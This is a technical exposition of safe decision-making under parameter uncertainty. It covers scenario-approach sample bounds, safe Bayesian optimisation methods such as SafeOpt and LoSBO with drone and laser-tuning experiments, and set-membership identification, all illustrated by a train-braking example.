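Random sampling avoids the exponential growth by giving up on the words "for all". Suppose that the designer has fixed an option and draws N parameter values independently from some probability distribution over Θ. If the violating values have a total probability above ε, each draw misses them with probability below 1 − ε, and all N draws miss them with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. The designer therefore chooses N so that

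(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β,

where β is a small probability of being misled (and has nothing to do with the β that set the size of an ellipsoid). If no draw violates the constraint, the designer can state with confidence 1 − β that the violating values have probability at most ε. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, this takes 1,375 draws, whether θ has two components or two thousand.

The calculation fails if the designer uses the same draws to choose the option, because an option chosen to pass those particular tests may do worse on others. Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti solved this problem for convex optimisation with the scenario approach, which dates from the mid-2000s. The designer draws N parameter values, called scenarios, and finds the best option that is safe for all of them. If the problem is convex with d decision variables, a sufficient number of scenarios is

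N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

Convexity helps because at most d of the scenarios determine the solution, and deleting the others would not change it. A bad solution would have to come from some group of d scenarios and also pass the remaining N − d by luck. The number of such groups grows with N, but much more slowly than the chance of passing shrinks.

The table gives the number of draws for β = 10⁻⁶.

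| Largest violating probability ε | Fixed option | Best of a convex problem, d = 5 | Best of a convex problem, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,375 | 3,764 | 22,764 |
| 0.1% | 13,809 | 37,632 | 227,632 |
| One in a million | 13.8 million | 37.6 million | 228 million |

The formula is a simplification, and the sharper condition that Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 requires only 2,334 scenarios for ε = 1% and d = 5. With one decision variable, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, so a planner looking for the train's largest safe command also needs only 1,375 draws. Lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only doubles the number of draws for a fixed option. Lowering ε increases the number much faster, because N is proportional to 1/ε.

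The number of scenarios required now depends on the number of decision variables instead of the number of unknown parameters. In model predictive control, each scenario can be a whole sequence of disturbances over the planning period, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes. A plan of 20 steps with two inputs per step has 40 decision variables, so the simple formula requires 10,764 scenarios at ε = 1%, however many numbers describe each disturbance.

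### Computing the risk after the design

The formula assumes that all d variables matter, but often only a few scenarios determine the solution. More recent theory uses the solution's complexity, which is the smallest number of scenarios that reproduce the same solution and is found after solving the problem. A lower complexity gives a smaller upper bound on the risk, the probability that a new scenario violates the constraint.

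Suppose a designer solves a convex problem with 100 variables and 5,000 scenarios. Before the designer sees the solution, the simple formula guarantees that the risk is at most 4.6%. If the solution turns out to depend on only five scenarios, the later theory lowers the bound to about 0.58%, again with β = 10⁻⁶. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) provides open-source software that solves linear, quadratic and semidefinite problems and computes this bound. The software also lets a designer relax some sampled constraints for a penalty. Every scenario that the solution violates then counts towards its complexity, so the relaxation raises the bound.

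The same scenarios can also certify a property that played no part in the design, so the designer needs no separate test data. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) shows that it is enough to add the number of scenarios that fail the new test to the complexity. If 12 of the 5,000 scenarios above fail a stricter requirement, the complexity is at most 17 and the risk of failing that requirement is at most about 1.0%. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) extends the theory to designs that must meet several requirements at once and certifies all of them together.

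Complexity is harder to determine without convexity. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* that the only general upper bound on complexity is then N, the number of scenarios, so a designer can't calculate in advance how many scenarios will be enough. Finding the complexity afterwards may require removing scenarios one at a time and solving a hard problem again after each removal. The theory also assumes that the solver finds the optimal solution, which it may not do when the problem is non-convex.

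Gallo and colleagues avoid these difficulties when the uncertainty affects only the limits, so that each constraint has the form g(a) ≤ b(θ). For each constraint, the scenario with the smallest b is then the strictest, so with q constraints, at most q scenarios matter. The bound holds for any option that satisfies them, optimal or not. They tested the method on deciding which power stations to switch on, using Spanish electricity demand. The bounds were slightly more conservative than those of the general theory but took far less computation.

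### What a sampled certificate leaves open

The test can miss a small region of unsafe parameters. Suppose the train has 318 m of track and overruns by 2.4 m in the worst case. The violating pairs (θ, φ) fill about one five-thousandth of the rectangle. If the designer draws 1,375 pairs uniformly, all of them miss this region about 76% of the time, and the designer accepts the option. The certificate is still correct, because it guarantees only that the probability of a violation is at most 1%. As Samari and colleagues note, no finite number of samples can bring ε down to zero, and rare violations are unacceptable in some safety-critical applications.

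Even a small ε can be misleading when the parameter is fixed. The train's brakes do not change at random from one stop to the next, so if this train has θ = 0.8 and φ = 0.1, it overruns every time it tries the option with 318 m left. The 1% measures the designer's uncertainty about which train this is and does not limit how often this train fails.

The certificate also applies only if new cases come from the same distribution as the samples. The theory is called distribution-free because the designer need not know what that distribution is. If a fleet has worn brakes and runs downhill, with θ uniform between 0.80 and 0.81 and φ uniform between 0.09 and 0.10, the same option fails in about 16% of cases.

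Random sampling can use few samples in high dimensions only because it tolerates small unsafe regions, with total probability up to ε. A Lipschitz constant can remove ε from the guarantee, but the number of samples needed then grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Suppose that Θ is a unit box and that every sample is safe with a margin of at least 0.1L. If some θ were unsafe, every point within 0.1 of it along each axis would have a margin below 0.1L. These points would fill at least a cube with sides of 0.1, even if θ were in a corner. The designer therefore needs enough samples that at least one would almost certainly land in such a cube. With two parameters the cube has a probability of 1%, so 1,375 uniform draws suffice for β = 10⁻⁶. With ten parameters its probability is 10⁻¹⁰, and the designer needs about 138 billion draws.

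Some control theorists think this is a good trade. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, argue that worst-case design is also risky, because the true parameters may lie outside the assumed set, and that designers tend to overlook this. They compare two controllers for a system with two uncertain parameters, each within a distance r of its nominal value. Controller A keeps the system stable for every parameter value up to r = 49.6, and controller B only up to r = 46.4, so A is better by the worst-case criterion. But at r = 60, A keeps the system stable for about 84% of the parameter values and B for 92.5%. At r = 49, where A still works for every value, B fails for less than 0.5% of them.

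A designer would normally run a fresh batch of simulations for each value of r to draw the curve of success rates against r. Chen and colleagues start with the largest set and reuse every sample that also falls in a smaller one. An earlier rule required 3.24 billion values of r to reach an accuracy of 10⁻⁵ on one problem with 1,800 uncertain dimensions. With reuse, that problem takes fewer simulations on average than running fresh batches for about 4,150 values. The curve doesn't show which controller is safer, because that depends on how likely large deviations are, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge designers generally don't know. In the train example, a designer who trusts the rectangle has no reason to accept an overrun inside it, but one who doubts the rectangle would want to know what happens beyond it.

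### Randomised simulators

Robot designers often train a controller in a simulator that draws new masses, friction coefficients and delays for each run, a practice known as domain randomisation. Here too, finitely many parameter values stand in for a continuum, but training alone gives no certificate of the kind described above. Training usually maximises average reward, so a controller may fail in some of the simulated worlds and still score well. The problem is also not convex, and even if it were, a network with a million adjustable weights would need about 200 million scenarios for ε = 1% under the simple formula.

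A designer can get a certificate by freezing the trained controller and testing it in new simulations. Because the controller is fixed before the draws are made, 1,375 fresh draws without a failure are enough for ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁶, regardless of network size. If the controller fails and the designer retrains it until it passes the same 1,375 cases, this simple calculation no longer applies.

When each simulation takes a lot of computation, the designer may prefer to choose the test cases. Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, fit a statistical model to the safety margins from the simulations run so far, then run the next simulation where the model's pass-or-fail prediction is least certain. For the train, the tests would cluster around the parameter values at which the stopping distance equals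 the remaining track. In three case studies, the method improved on earlier techniques by up to 50%. It produces a map of the safe and unsafe parameters with an estimated confidence at each point, but that confidence depends on the fitted model. Quindlen and colleagues warn that predictions are less accurate where few simulations were run.

Fresh simulations still give no guarantee for a real robot whose parameters follow a different distribution. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) surround each data point with a region of possible disturbances and count a failure if any point in the region fails. The designer trains against only a few points from each region, but the bound on the risk covers the whole region. If every real case lies within the region around a corresponding simulated one, the bound also holds for the real system. *Adversarially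 and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) applies related results to energy storage, where the distribution in use may differ from the sampled one by a limited Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In both cases the designer has to supply the size of the mismatch, which simulations alone can't reveal.

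## How are safe options found when the options are continuous too?

A designer can safely leave out some of the options, as long as the system checks each remaining option against every parameter value and at least one remaining option is safe. Leaving out options this way can only reduce performance. Omitting parameter values, however, can make an unsafe option look safe. In the train example, checking only the four midpoints underestimated the longest stopping distance by 19 m.

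Suppose the train's controller chooses from five commands: −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 m/s². With 300 m of track left at 20 m/s, commands of −0.372 or below are safe, so the controller picks −0.4. Under the best-guess parameters, the train is then about 0.03 m/s slower after one second than necessary. With 286 m left, only commands of −0.987 or below are safe, and the list contains none, since even −0.8 would need 290.2 m in the worst case. The designer can prevent this by adding a fallback to the list, here full braking, which needs 285.7 m.

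### Moving a proposal to the nearest safe option

A system can also search the continuous range directly. Often another controller, such as a trained neural network, has already proposed an option a₀. Action projection replaces it with the closest option that satisfies the robust constraint:

minimise ‖a − a₀‖² subject to g(a, θ) ≤ 0 for all θ in Θ.

A safe proposal stays as it is. With 300 m left, a proposed command of 0.5 becomes −0.372.

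The problem is easiest when g is convex in a for every θ. The safe options then form a convex set, and exactly one of them is closest to the proposal. In the earlier ellipsoid example, the limit was 1.3 and the proposal (0, 1) failed with a score of 1.5. Scaling it down gave (0, 0.867), which is 0.133 away. If components may be negative, projecting the proposal onto the safe set gives (−0.06, 0.91), which is 0.111 away. Projection reduces the second component by less and makes up the difference by changing the first, whose effect has little uncertainty.

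Without convexity, the closest safe option may not be unique. A robot heading straight for a pillar can swerve equally far to the left or right, and a tiny change in the proposal can switch the answer from one side to the other. The closest safe option may also perform worse than a more distant one, because the formula measures only the change in the command, not the loss in performance.

To guard against running out of time, the solver can start from the fallback and keep the last option that passed the full check. For the train, the controller can repeatedly halve the interval between −1 and 0.5, each time keeping the half whose lower end is safe and upper end is unsafe. After five checks it has found −0.39, and stopping after any earlier check would also have given a safe command.

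### Learning which options are safe by trying them

Projection requires a model that lets the system compute the worst case for every option. An engineer tuning a real machine may have no such model and may learn whether a setting is safe only by trying it. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tries settings one at a time and uses the results to work out which others are safe. These settings are options in the sense used here, though papers on SafeOpt call them parameters.

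Let s(a) be the safety margin of option a on the real machine. It equals −g, so the option is safe when s(a) is at least 0. The unknown θ is now the whole function s, and the consistent set contains every function that fits the assumptions and the data.

SafeOpt models this function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite number of options have a joint normal distribution. The designer chooses a kernel k(a, a′), which gives the covariance between the values at two options. It is usually large for neighbouring options, so a trial of one also provides information about the others nearby. If the mean is zero before any trials, the estimate μ and the variance v after trials with results y are

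μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹y

v(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹k(a).

Here K contains the covariances between the options tried so far, k(a) contains those between a and each tried option, τ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose an engineer is tuning a single dial. Before any trials, the margin at each setting has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two settings a distance r apart have correlation exp(−r²/2). Measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A trial at setting 0 gives a margin of 1.5. At setting 0.5, the estimate becomes 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.48. The lower bound, two standard deviations below the estimate, is 0.35. This is above zero, so the setting counts as safe. At setting 1, the estimate is still 0.90, but the lower bound is −0.69. After this trial, only settings between about −0.65 and 0.65 count as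 safe.

SafeOpt works in a loop:

1. The engineer supplies at least one option that is already known to be safe.
2. The algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the margin and the performance of every option. It intersects them with the earlier bounds, so they never widen.
3. It updates the set of certified options. The original version takes the lower bound at a certified option, subtracts a Lipschitz constant times the distance to a new option, and certifies the new one if the result is at least 0. A common variant uses the Gaussian process bound at the new option directly, as in the dial example.
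4. It lists the certified options that could be the best, meaning those whose upper performance bound is at least as high as every certified option's lower bound.
5. It lists the certified options that could enlarge the set. If the margin at such an option turned out to equal its upper bound, at least one new option would become certified.
6. It tries the option on either list whose bounds are furthest apart, and returns to step 2 with the result.

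If the engineer next tries setting 0.65 and measures a margin of 1.2, the certified range extends to about 1.17 on that side.

Step 5 maps the safe options, which can be necessary for finding the best one. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested what happens without such a step. They restricted a standard method that looks only for the optimum to certified options and ran it on 50 random problems with two-dimensional options. When the margin and the performance were the same function, the method did about as well as SafeOpt, because the edge of the safe set was often also a promising place to look for the optimum. When they were independent functions, it did very poorly, because nothing led it to try mediocre-looking options at the edge, even if better ones lay beyond them.

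Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended SafeOpt to several safety constraints that are separate from performance in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*. For a finite set of options, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm tries only safe options and, after a finite number of trials, identifies one whose performance is within ε of the best it can safely reach. The bound on the number of trials grows with the number of reachable options and, as ε shrinks, at least as fast as 1/ε².

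An option is reachable if the algorithm could certify it step by step from the starting set, knowing each margin to within ε. If a wide unsafe gap separates two regions of safe options, SafeOpt may never find the second region, even if it contains the best option. No method that certifies options only from their neighbours can cross such a gap without risking an unsafe trial.

### Tuning a drone without crashing it

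Berkenkamp and colleagues tested SafeOpt on a small quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, whose proprietary onboard controller they could not model. In the first experiment, an option consisted of two gains, each between −0.6 and 0.1. They deliberately included positive gains, which would have caused a crash. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre while overhead cameras tracked its position. The only safety constraint was that performance must not fall significantly below that of the poor but stable starting controller. In 30 trials, SafeOpt found a faster and smoother controller and tried no option below the threshold. Each decision took well under a second on a laptop.

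The second experiment used a nonlinear controller with a time constant and a damping ratio. A shorter time constant makes the drone correct its position more aggressively. The only constraint was again on performance, now measured by tracking error, and SafeOpt tried shorter and shorter time constants. These amplified the measurement noise until the drone crashed. SafeOpt had enforced the constraint, but a small tracking error does not guarantee stable flight. After Berkenkamp and colleagues added a limit of 0.5 rad/s on the drone's angular velocity, SafeOpt stopped expanding the safe set before it reached time constants that short.

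They then had the drone fly a circle of 1 m radius at 1 m/s. The limit on angular velocity stayed the same, and the root-mean-square tracking error was limited to 0.2 m. All trials stayed within both limits. To increase the speed, they included it in the Gaussian process as an external condition, so results at one speed also provided information about others. Each new trial used the highest speed for which the algorithm had identified a safe setting. The drone reached 1.8 m/s, and any higher speed would have violated the limit on tracking error. The best safe settings at that speed were less aggressive than at 1 m/s.

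These results are weaker evidence for the theorem than they seem, because the experiments did not use the bounds it requires. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant and set the bounds at two standard deviations, which they describe as roughly limiting the probability of failure in each trial rather than over the whole run. A normally distributed value falls more than two standard deviations below its mean about 2.3% of the time. If all 30 trials were independent and at the edge of the certified set, the chance of at least one unsafe trial would be about 50%. The real risk was probably much lower, because most trials are not at the edge and the kernel settings for the nonlinear controller were cautious, but the theorem does not bound it.

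### A bound that nobody can check

For the guarantee to hold over the whole run, the bounds must extend this many standard deviations from the estimate:

B + 4τ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here γ is the most information the trials so far could have provided about the unknown functions, and B is an upper limit on their norm. The norm measures how large and how irregular a function is relative to the chosen kernel. With the dial's kernel, a bump of height 3 with the same shape as the kernel has norm 3. If the bump is less than about 71% as wide as the kernel, its norm is infinite, however low the bump is.

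Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that engineers currently have no way to derive B for a realistic system. Mathematicians have many formulas for the norm, but these require exact knowledge of the function or yield only lower limits, and none gives an upper limit based on ordinary engineering knowledge. Engineers also can't tune B in preliminary trials, because those trials would already have to be safe. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt used a convenient constant instead, such as 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations.

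They tested this shortcut on 100 random functions with norm 10. For each function they generated 10,000 noisy data sets and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the estimate everywhere. On average, the function left this band in 27% of data sets, although the rate varied widely between functions. They then ran several versions of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. The versions with a stated norm used a sharper formula for the bounds than the one above. The last column of the table shows where the final option's value fell between the safety threshold (0%) and the function's maximum (100%).

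| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
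| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

An engineer who doesn't know the norm can't solve the problem by overestimating it. Doubling the correct value left SafeOpt unable to start in more than two thirds of the runs. Even the correct norm doesn't ensure safety if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt a kernel that assumed correlations over distances four times too long, unsafe trials reappeared.

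Their alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), no longer uses the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. It requires a Lipschitz constant L for the margin as a function of the option, and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring a margin y at option a, it certifies every option a′ for which

y − E − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0.

This follows because the true margin at a is at least y − E and can fall by at most L‖a − a′‖ between a and a′. If L = 2 and E = 0.3 for the dial, the first measurement of 1.5 certifies every setting within 0.6. If the two assumptions are correct, this guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which certified option to try next, so a poor kernel can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

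In return, LoSBO gives up SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding the best reachable option. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they saw no such cases in their experiments. The noise limit also excludes Gaussian noise, which has no maximum. If E is exactly the largest possible error, a safe option with a margin near zero can produce a negative reading and set off a false alarm. In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues therefore set E to twice that error, which makes the search more cautious.

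The choice between the two methods depends largely on which assumption an engineer can justify. Fiedler and colleagues prefer the Lipschitz constant because it is easy to interpret as the greatest rate at which the margin can change. Berkenkamp and colleagues left it out of their experiments because a wrong value can make the search too cautious or unsafe, and they found a kernel more intuitive to specify. The table doesn't resolve this disagreement, because Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%, which nobody can do for a real machine. LoSBO's zero follows from its proof when L and E are correct, but it doesn't show how often engineers would choose correct values. If the dial's true constant were 4 instead of 2, the margin at a certified setting could be as low as −1.2.

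A Lipschitz constant is still easier to question than a function norm. An engineer can judge from experience with similar machines whether a small change in a setting could plausibly change the safety margin as much as the constant allows. For trials in which a single failure is unacceptable, LoSBO therefore offers a guarantee that people can examine more easily.

### Searching without a grid of options

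SafeOpt normally searches a grid of options. The grid does not weaken the safety guarantee, because the bounds hold for every option at once and the algorithm tries only certified ones. But it can stop the search. If the dial had only whole-number settings, the first trial would certify no new setting. Repeating the trial would not help, because the uncertainty at setting 1 comes mainly from its distance from the setting already tried, not from noise.

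A fine grid quickly becomes too large as the number of dimensions grows. In step 5, the algorithm may have to compare every certified option with every uncertified one. With 50 values per dimension and half the options certified, that is about 1.6 million pairs in two dimensions and nearly 10 trillion in four. Fiedler and colleagues consider SafeOpt impractical above three dimensions.

*Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues, 2022) keeps SafeOpt's definitions but replaces the grid with optimisation problems. To find an option that could enlarge the safe set, a solver searches for a certified option and an uncertified one, where the first might help certify the second. The solver uses pattern search, which tests a few points around the current one, doubles the step length after an improvement and halves it otherwise. The search stops when the step length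 falls below a threshold, which the engineer can raise to get a faster but less accurate result.

Zagorowska and colleagues tuned three gains of a controller for a ball-screw drive, a mechanism that turns rotation into linear motion. Ordinary SafeOpt with 2,500 grid points, or about 14 per dimension, reached a score of −4.3 in 56 seconds, where values closer to zero are better. Their solver-based version reached −3.4 in 17 seconds. It was sensitive to its settings, and with a larger initial step it finished in 6 seconds but scored −5.8. They leave the solver's effect on the safety guarantee to future work. Missing the most informative option only reduces performance, but the system should recompute the lower bound at the option the solver returns before trying it.

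Bottero and colleagues' method, ISE-BO, replaces the two lists with a measure of information. It measures uncertainty about whether an option is safe, which is one bit if the probability of safety is 50% and only 0.08 bits if it is 99%. For each certified option, the method computes how much trying it is expected to reduce this uncertainty for some other option, and how much it is expected to reveal about the best achievable performance. It then tries the option for which the larger of these two numbers is highest. ISE-BO needs neither a grid nor a Lipschitz constant, but it also searches over pairs of options, so a problem with ten-dimensional options requires a twenty-dimensional search. The convergence proofs cover only finite sets of options, and the safety guarantee still depends on the function norm.

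ISE-BO performed about as well as SafeOpt on the random two-dimensional problems. Bottero and colleagues also ran it in four and six dimensions, restricting each search to a random line, and it found better options than SafeOpt-style methods in the same number of trials. But they had made one half of the space noisier than the other, and ISE-BO, unlike SafeOpt, takes noise levels into account when it chooses a trial. The test therefore shows an advantage when noise is uneven, but is weaker evidence of the effect of dimension alone.

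In LoSBO, each measurement certifies a ball of radius (y − E)/L around the option tried, so after 100 trials the safe set consists of about 100 balls. Fiedler and colleagues' LoS-GP-UCB algorithm uses this simple structure to search for the option with the highest upper bound on performance, running an ordinary gradient search from several starting points inside each ball. It does not list the options that might enlarge the safe set. If the search gets stuck at a local optimum, the chosen option may perform worse, but it is still safe because every point in the ball is already certified.

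In one dimension, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with the correct norm. Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on standard test functions with two, six and ten dimensions, but compared it only with random search there. In ten dimensions the balls cover very little of the space, since a hundred balls of radius 0.1 fill at most about one part in 39 million of a unit box. The algorithm can move step by step towards better options, but it cannot map the whole safe region.

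*Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest application. LineBO draws a line through the best option found so far, often in a random direction, and runs SafeOpt only along that line. It then repeats the process with a new line through the new best option. A thousand grid points cover a line finely, whatever the number of dimensions. One Gaussian process covers the whole space, so results from earlier lines help certify options on later ones as safe.

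Kirschner and colleagues used LineBO to increase the pulse energy of SwissFEL, a free-electron laser in Switzerland that accelerates electrons to produce X-rays. They tuned up to 40 settings while keeping safety-critical quantities, such as the loss of electrons from the beam, within their limits. Each measurement on such a machine takes less than a second, so researchers can run far more trials than on most robots.

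LineBO makes each step manageable, but it can still need many steps. Kirschner and colleagues prove that, without safety constraints, the error after K random lines shrinks roughly like (1/K)^(2/(m−1)), down to the accuracy of the search on each line. Here m is the number of dimensions that affect performance, which can be much smaller than the number of settings. Halving the error takes twice as many lines if m = 3 and 32 times as many if m = 11. Progress is much faster once the search is close to a local optimum where the function is bowl-shaped. With safety constraints, an unsafe stretch can also block a line before it reaches a better option, and the method must then look for a route along other lines.

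## How does a system narrow the parameter set while it is running?

So far the train's rectangle has stayed the same, although every use of the brakes provides evidence about θ and φ. In set-membership identification, the system starts with a set Θ₀ that should contain the true value, based for example on the manufacturer's tolerances. After each observation, it deletes the parameter values that could not have produced the result.

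### Deleting what an observation contradicts

Suppose that each measurement y depends linearly on the parameters, apart from an error w of size at most E:

y = θ·z + w, with |w| ≤ E.

The system knows z. For the train, whose parameter is the pair (θ, φ), z is (u, 1) and the product is θu + φ. A parameter value survives the measurement if it can explain y with an error no larger than E, so the new set is

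Θₖ₊₁ = Θₖ ∩ {θ : |yₖ − θ·zₖ| ≤ E}.

With two parameters, the set in braces is a strip between two parallel lines.

This update never deletes the true value θ*, provided that Θ₀ contains it and E is correct. For the true value, yₖ − θ*·zₖ is the error wₖ, which is at most E, so θ* lies in every strip. This holds without assuming a probability distribution for the errors, which may even be the same every time. The sets are also nested, because an intersection cannot add anything to Θₖ, so an option that was safe for every θ in the old set is safe for every θ in the new one. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) requires only these two properties of an identification method, and its safety filter can use any method that has both.

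Suppose the train tests its brakes early in a journey. The controller commands −1, and the sensor measures an acceleration of −0.95 m/s² with an error of at most 0.05. The true acceleration, −θ + φ, lies between −1.00 and −0.90, so θ − φ lies in [0.90, 1.00]. In the worst case, full braking from 20 m/s now takes 20²/(2 × 0.90) = 222.2 m instead of 285.7 m.

Both parameters are still uncertain. θ can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.1, and φ can still take any value in its original range. The measurement has ruled out only certain combinations, including weak brakes with a strong forward push.

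The rectangle has become a parallelogram with corners (0.8, −0.1), (0.9, −0.1), (1.1, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.1). Checking corners still works because the stopping distance is convex. If the train accelerates at u = 0.5 for one second at 20 m/s and then brakes fully, the worst corner is now (1.0, 0.1), where the train needs 256.1 m. With 300 m left, the robust constraint ruled out this option before the brake test, when the worst case was 320.4 m. After one test, the option passes with about 44 m to spare.

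### Exact shapes grow and simple shapes lose information

The train gets none of this benefit if the system stores Θ as a box. The smallest box around the parallelogram has θ in [0.8, 1.1] and φ in [−0.1, 0.1]. It contains the point (0.8, 0.1), which the measurement ruled out, so the worst stopping distance under full braking is 285.7 m again. The box is safe because it contains the whole parallelogram, but it no longer records how θ and φ are linked.

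An exact polytope preserves the link between parameters, but each measurement adds two inequalities to its description. A sensor that reports ten times a second therefore adds 72,000 in an hour. Many are redundant, but finding and removing them also takes computation. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* that linear programming can handle the exact set, but that the number of constraints grows in proportion to the amount of data.

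Updating a box takes little computation. In *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, Lopez, Slotine and How (2020) simulate a safety controller for the pitch of an aircraft. They use a linear program to find the parameter values that fit a batch of measurements, then intersect the result with the old set by keeping the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds for each parameter.

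If the system encloses the parameter set in a box after each measurement, the order of the measurements can affect the result. Suppose the train also coasts with u = 0 and measures an acceleration of 0.03 m/s², so φ lies in [−0.02, 0.08]. If the brake test comes first, θ stays in [0.8, 1.1] and the worst stopping distance is 277.8 m. If the coasting test comes first, the brake test narrows θ to [0.88, 1.08] and the worst stopping distance is 250 m. The exact set gives 222.2 m in either order.

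A designer can reduce the loss by storing the last few strips and fitting a box to all of them together, which gives 250 m here regardless of order. The designer can also use a polytope whose faces always point in the same directions. If the system stores upper and lower bounds on θ, φ and θ − φ, it needs only six numbers and keeps the 222.2 m. However, the designer must know in advance that θ − φ matters, which is easy for a train but may be hard for a system with dozens of parameters.

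Zonotopes can represent links between parameters without a fixed list of directions. A zonotope consists of a centre c plus any combination of certain vectors, called generators, with weights between −1 and 1. The train's parallelogram is a zonotope with centre (0.95, 0) and generators (0.1, 0.1) and (0.05, 0). Cutting a zonotope with a strip usually produces some other shape, so the system has to enclose the result in a new zonotope. *Zonotope-based Set-membership Parameter Identification of Linear Systems with Additive and Multiplicative Uncertainties* (2017) uses a formula for this. If the columns of a matrix H are the old generators and λ is any vector, then

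new centre = c + λ(y − z·c)

new generators = the columns of (I − λzᵀ)H, together with λE.

The formula is valid because, for any surviving θ, the error y − z·θ equals Et for some t between −1 and 1. Adding λ(y − z·θ − Et) to θ therefore adds zero, and rearranging the sum gives the new zonotope. The choice of λ affects only how tightly the zonotope fits. For the brake test, λ = (−1, 0) reproduces the parallelogram exactly. But each measurement adds a generator, so this description grows too, unless the system merges generators, which enlarges the set.

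An ellipsoid has a fixed number of coefficients, however many measurements the system makes. But the smallest ellipsoid around the part of an old ellipsoid inside a strip usually extends beyond the old one, so the sets are no longer nested. For such cases, Didier and colleagues suggest replacing the old set only when the new one lies inside it.

When the equations are polynomial rather than linear, the exact set can have curved sides. *A probabilistic interpretation of set-membership filtering* (2015) encloses such sets in polytopes, although its sets contain possible states rather than possible parameters. In one example, a polytope defined by nine linear inequalities replaces the exact set, and the next update starts from this slightly larger polytope.

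### How fast the set shrinks

Hard limits on the error can make learning unusually fast. Suppose the train repeats its brake test T times and the errors are independent and uniform between −0.05 and 0.05. Since θ − φ is within 0.05 of every reading, it must lie between the highest reading minus 0.05 and the lowest reading plus 0.05. The width of this interval is 0.1 minus the gap between the highest and lowest readings, which averages 0.2/(T + 1), or 0.002 after 99 tests. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around the average of the same readings would be about 0.011 wide. The confidence interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, while the interval from the hard limits shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, because a single reading with an error near the limit rules out almost every value on one side of the true one.

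Li and colleagues proved the first such rate for linear dynamical systems, where each state depends on earlier noise, so the measurements are not independent. With n states and m inputs, the diameter of Θ after T steps is at most of order n^1.5 (n + m)²/T up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. For the same systems, the error of least squares is of order √(n + m)/√T. The proof makes three main assumptions:

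- The noise is independent from step to step, has the same distribution each time, and stays within a known limit in every component.
- The limit is tight, so the noise comes arbitrarily close to both extremes in every component. For the 1/T rate, the probability of coming within ε of an extreme must be at least proportional to ε.
- The states and inputs remain bounded and vary enough to provide information about every combination of parameters.

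These assumptions determine only how fast the set shrinks. The truth stays in the set as long as the noise respects its limit.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a linear model of a Boeing 747's flight dynamics, with uniform noise and with Gaussian noise cut off at a limit. The hard sets were smaller than 90% confidence regions from least squares and shrank faster. Part of this advantage may come from loose constants in the general inequalities behind those regions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In the train calculation, however, the hard set also beats an ordinary confidence interval without loose constants.

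The theoretical bound gets much worse as the system grows. For a system without inputs, doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by about 11. In simulations with different numbers of states, the hard sets did not scale significantly worse than the confidence regions, so Li and colleagues suspect that the proof gives too loose a bound.

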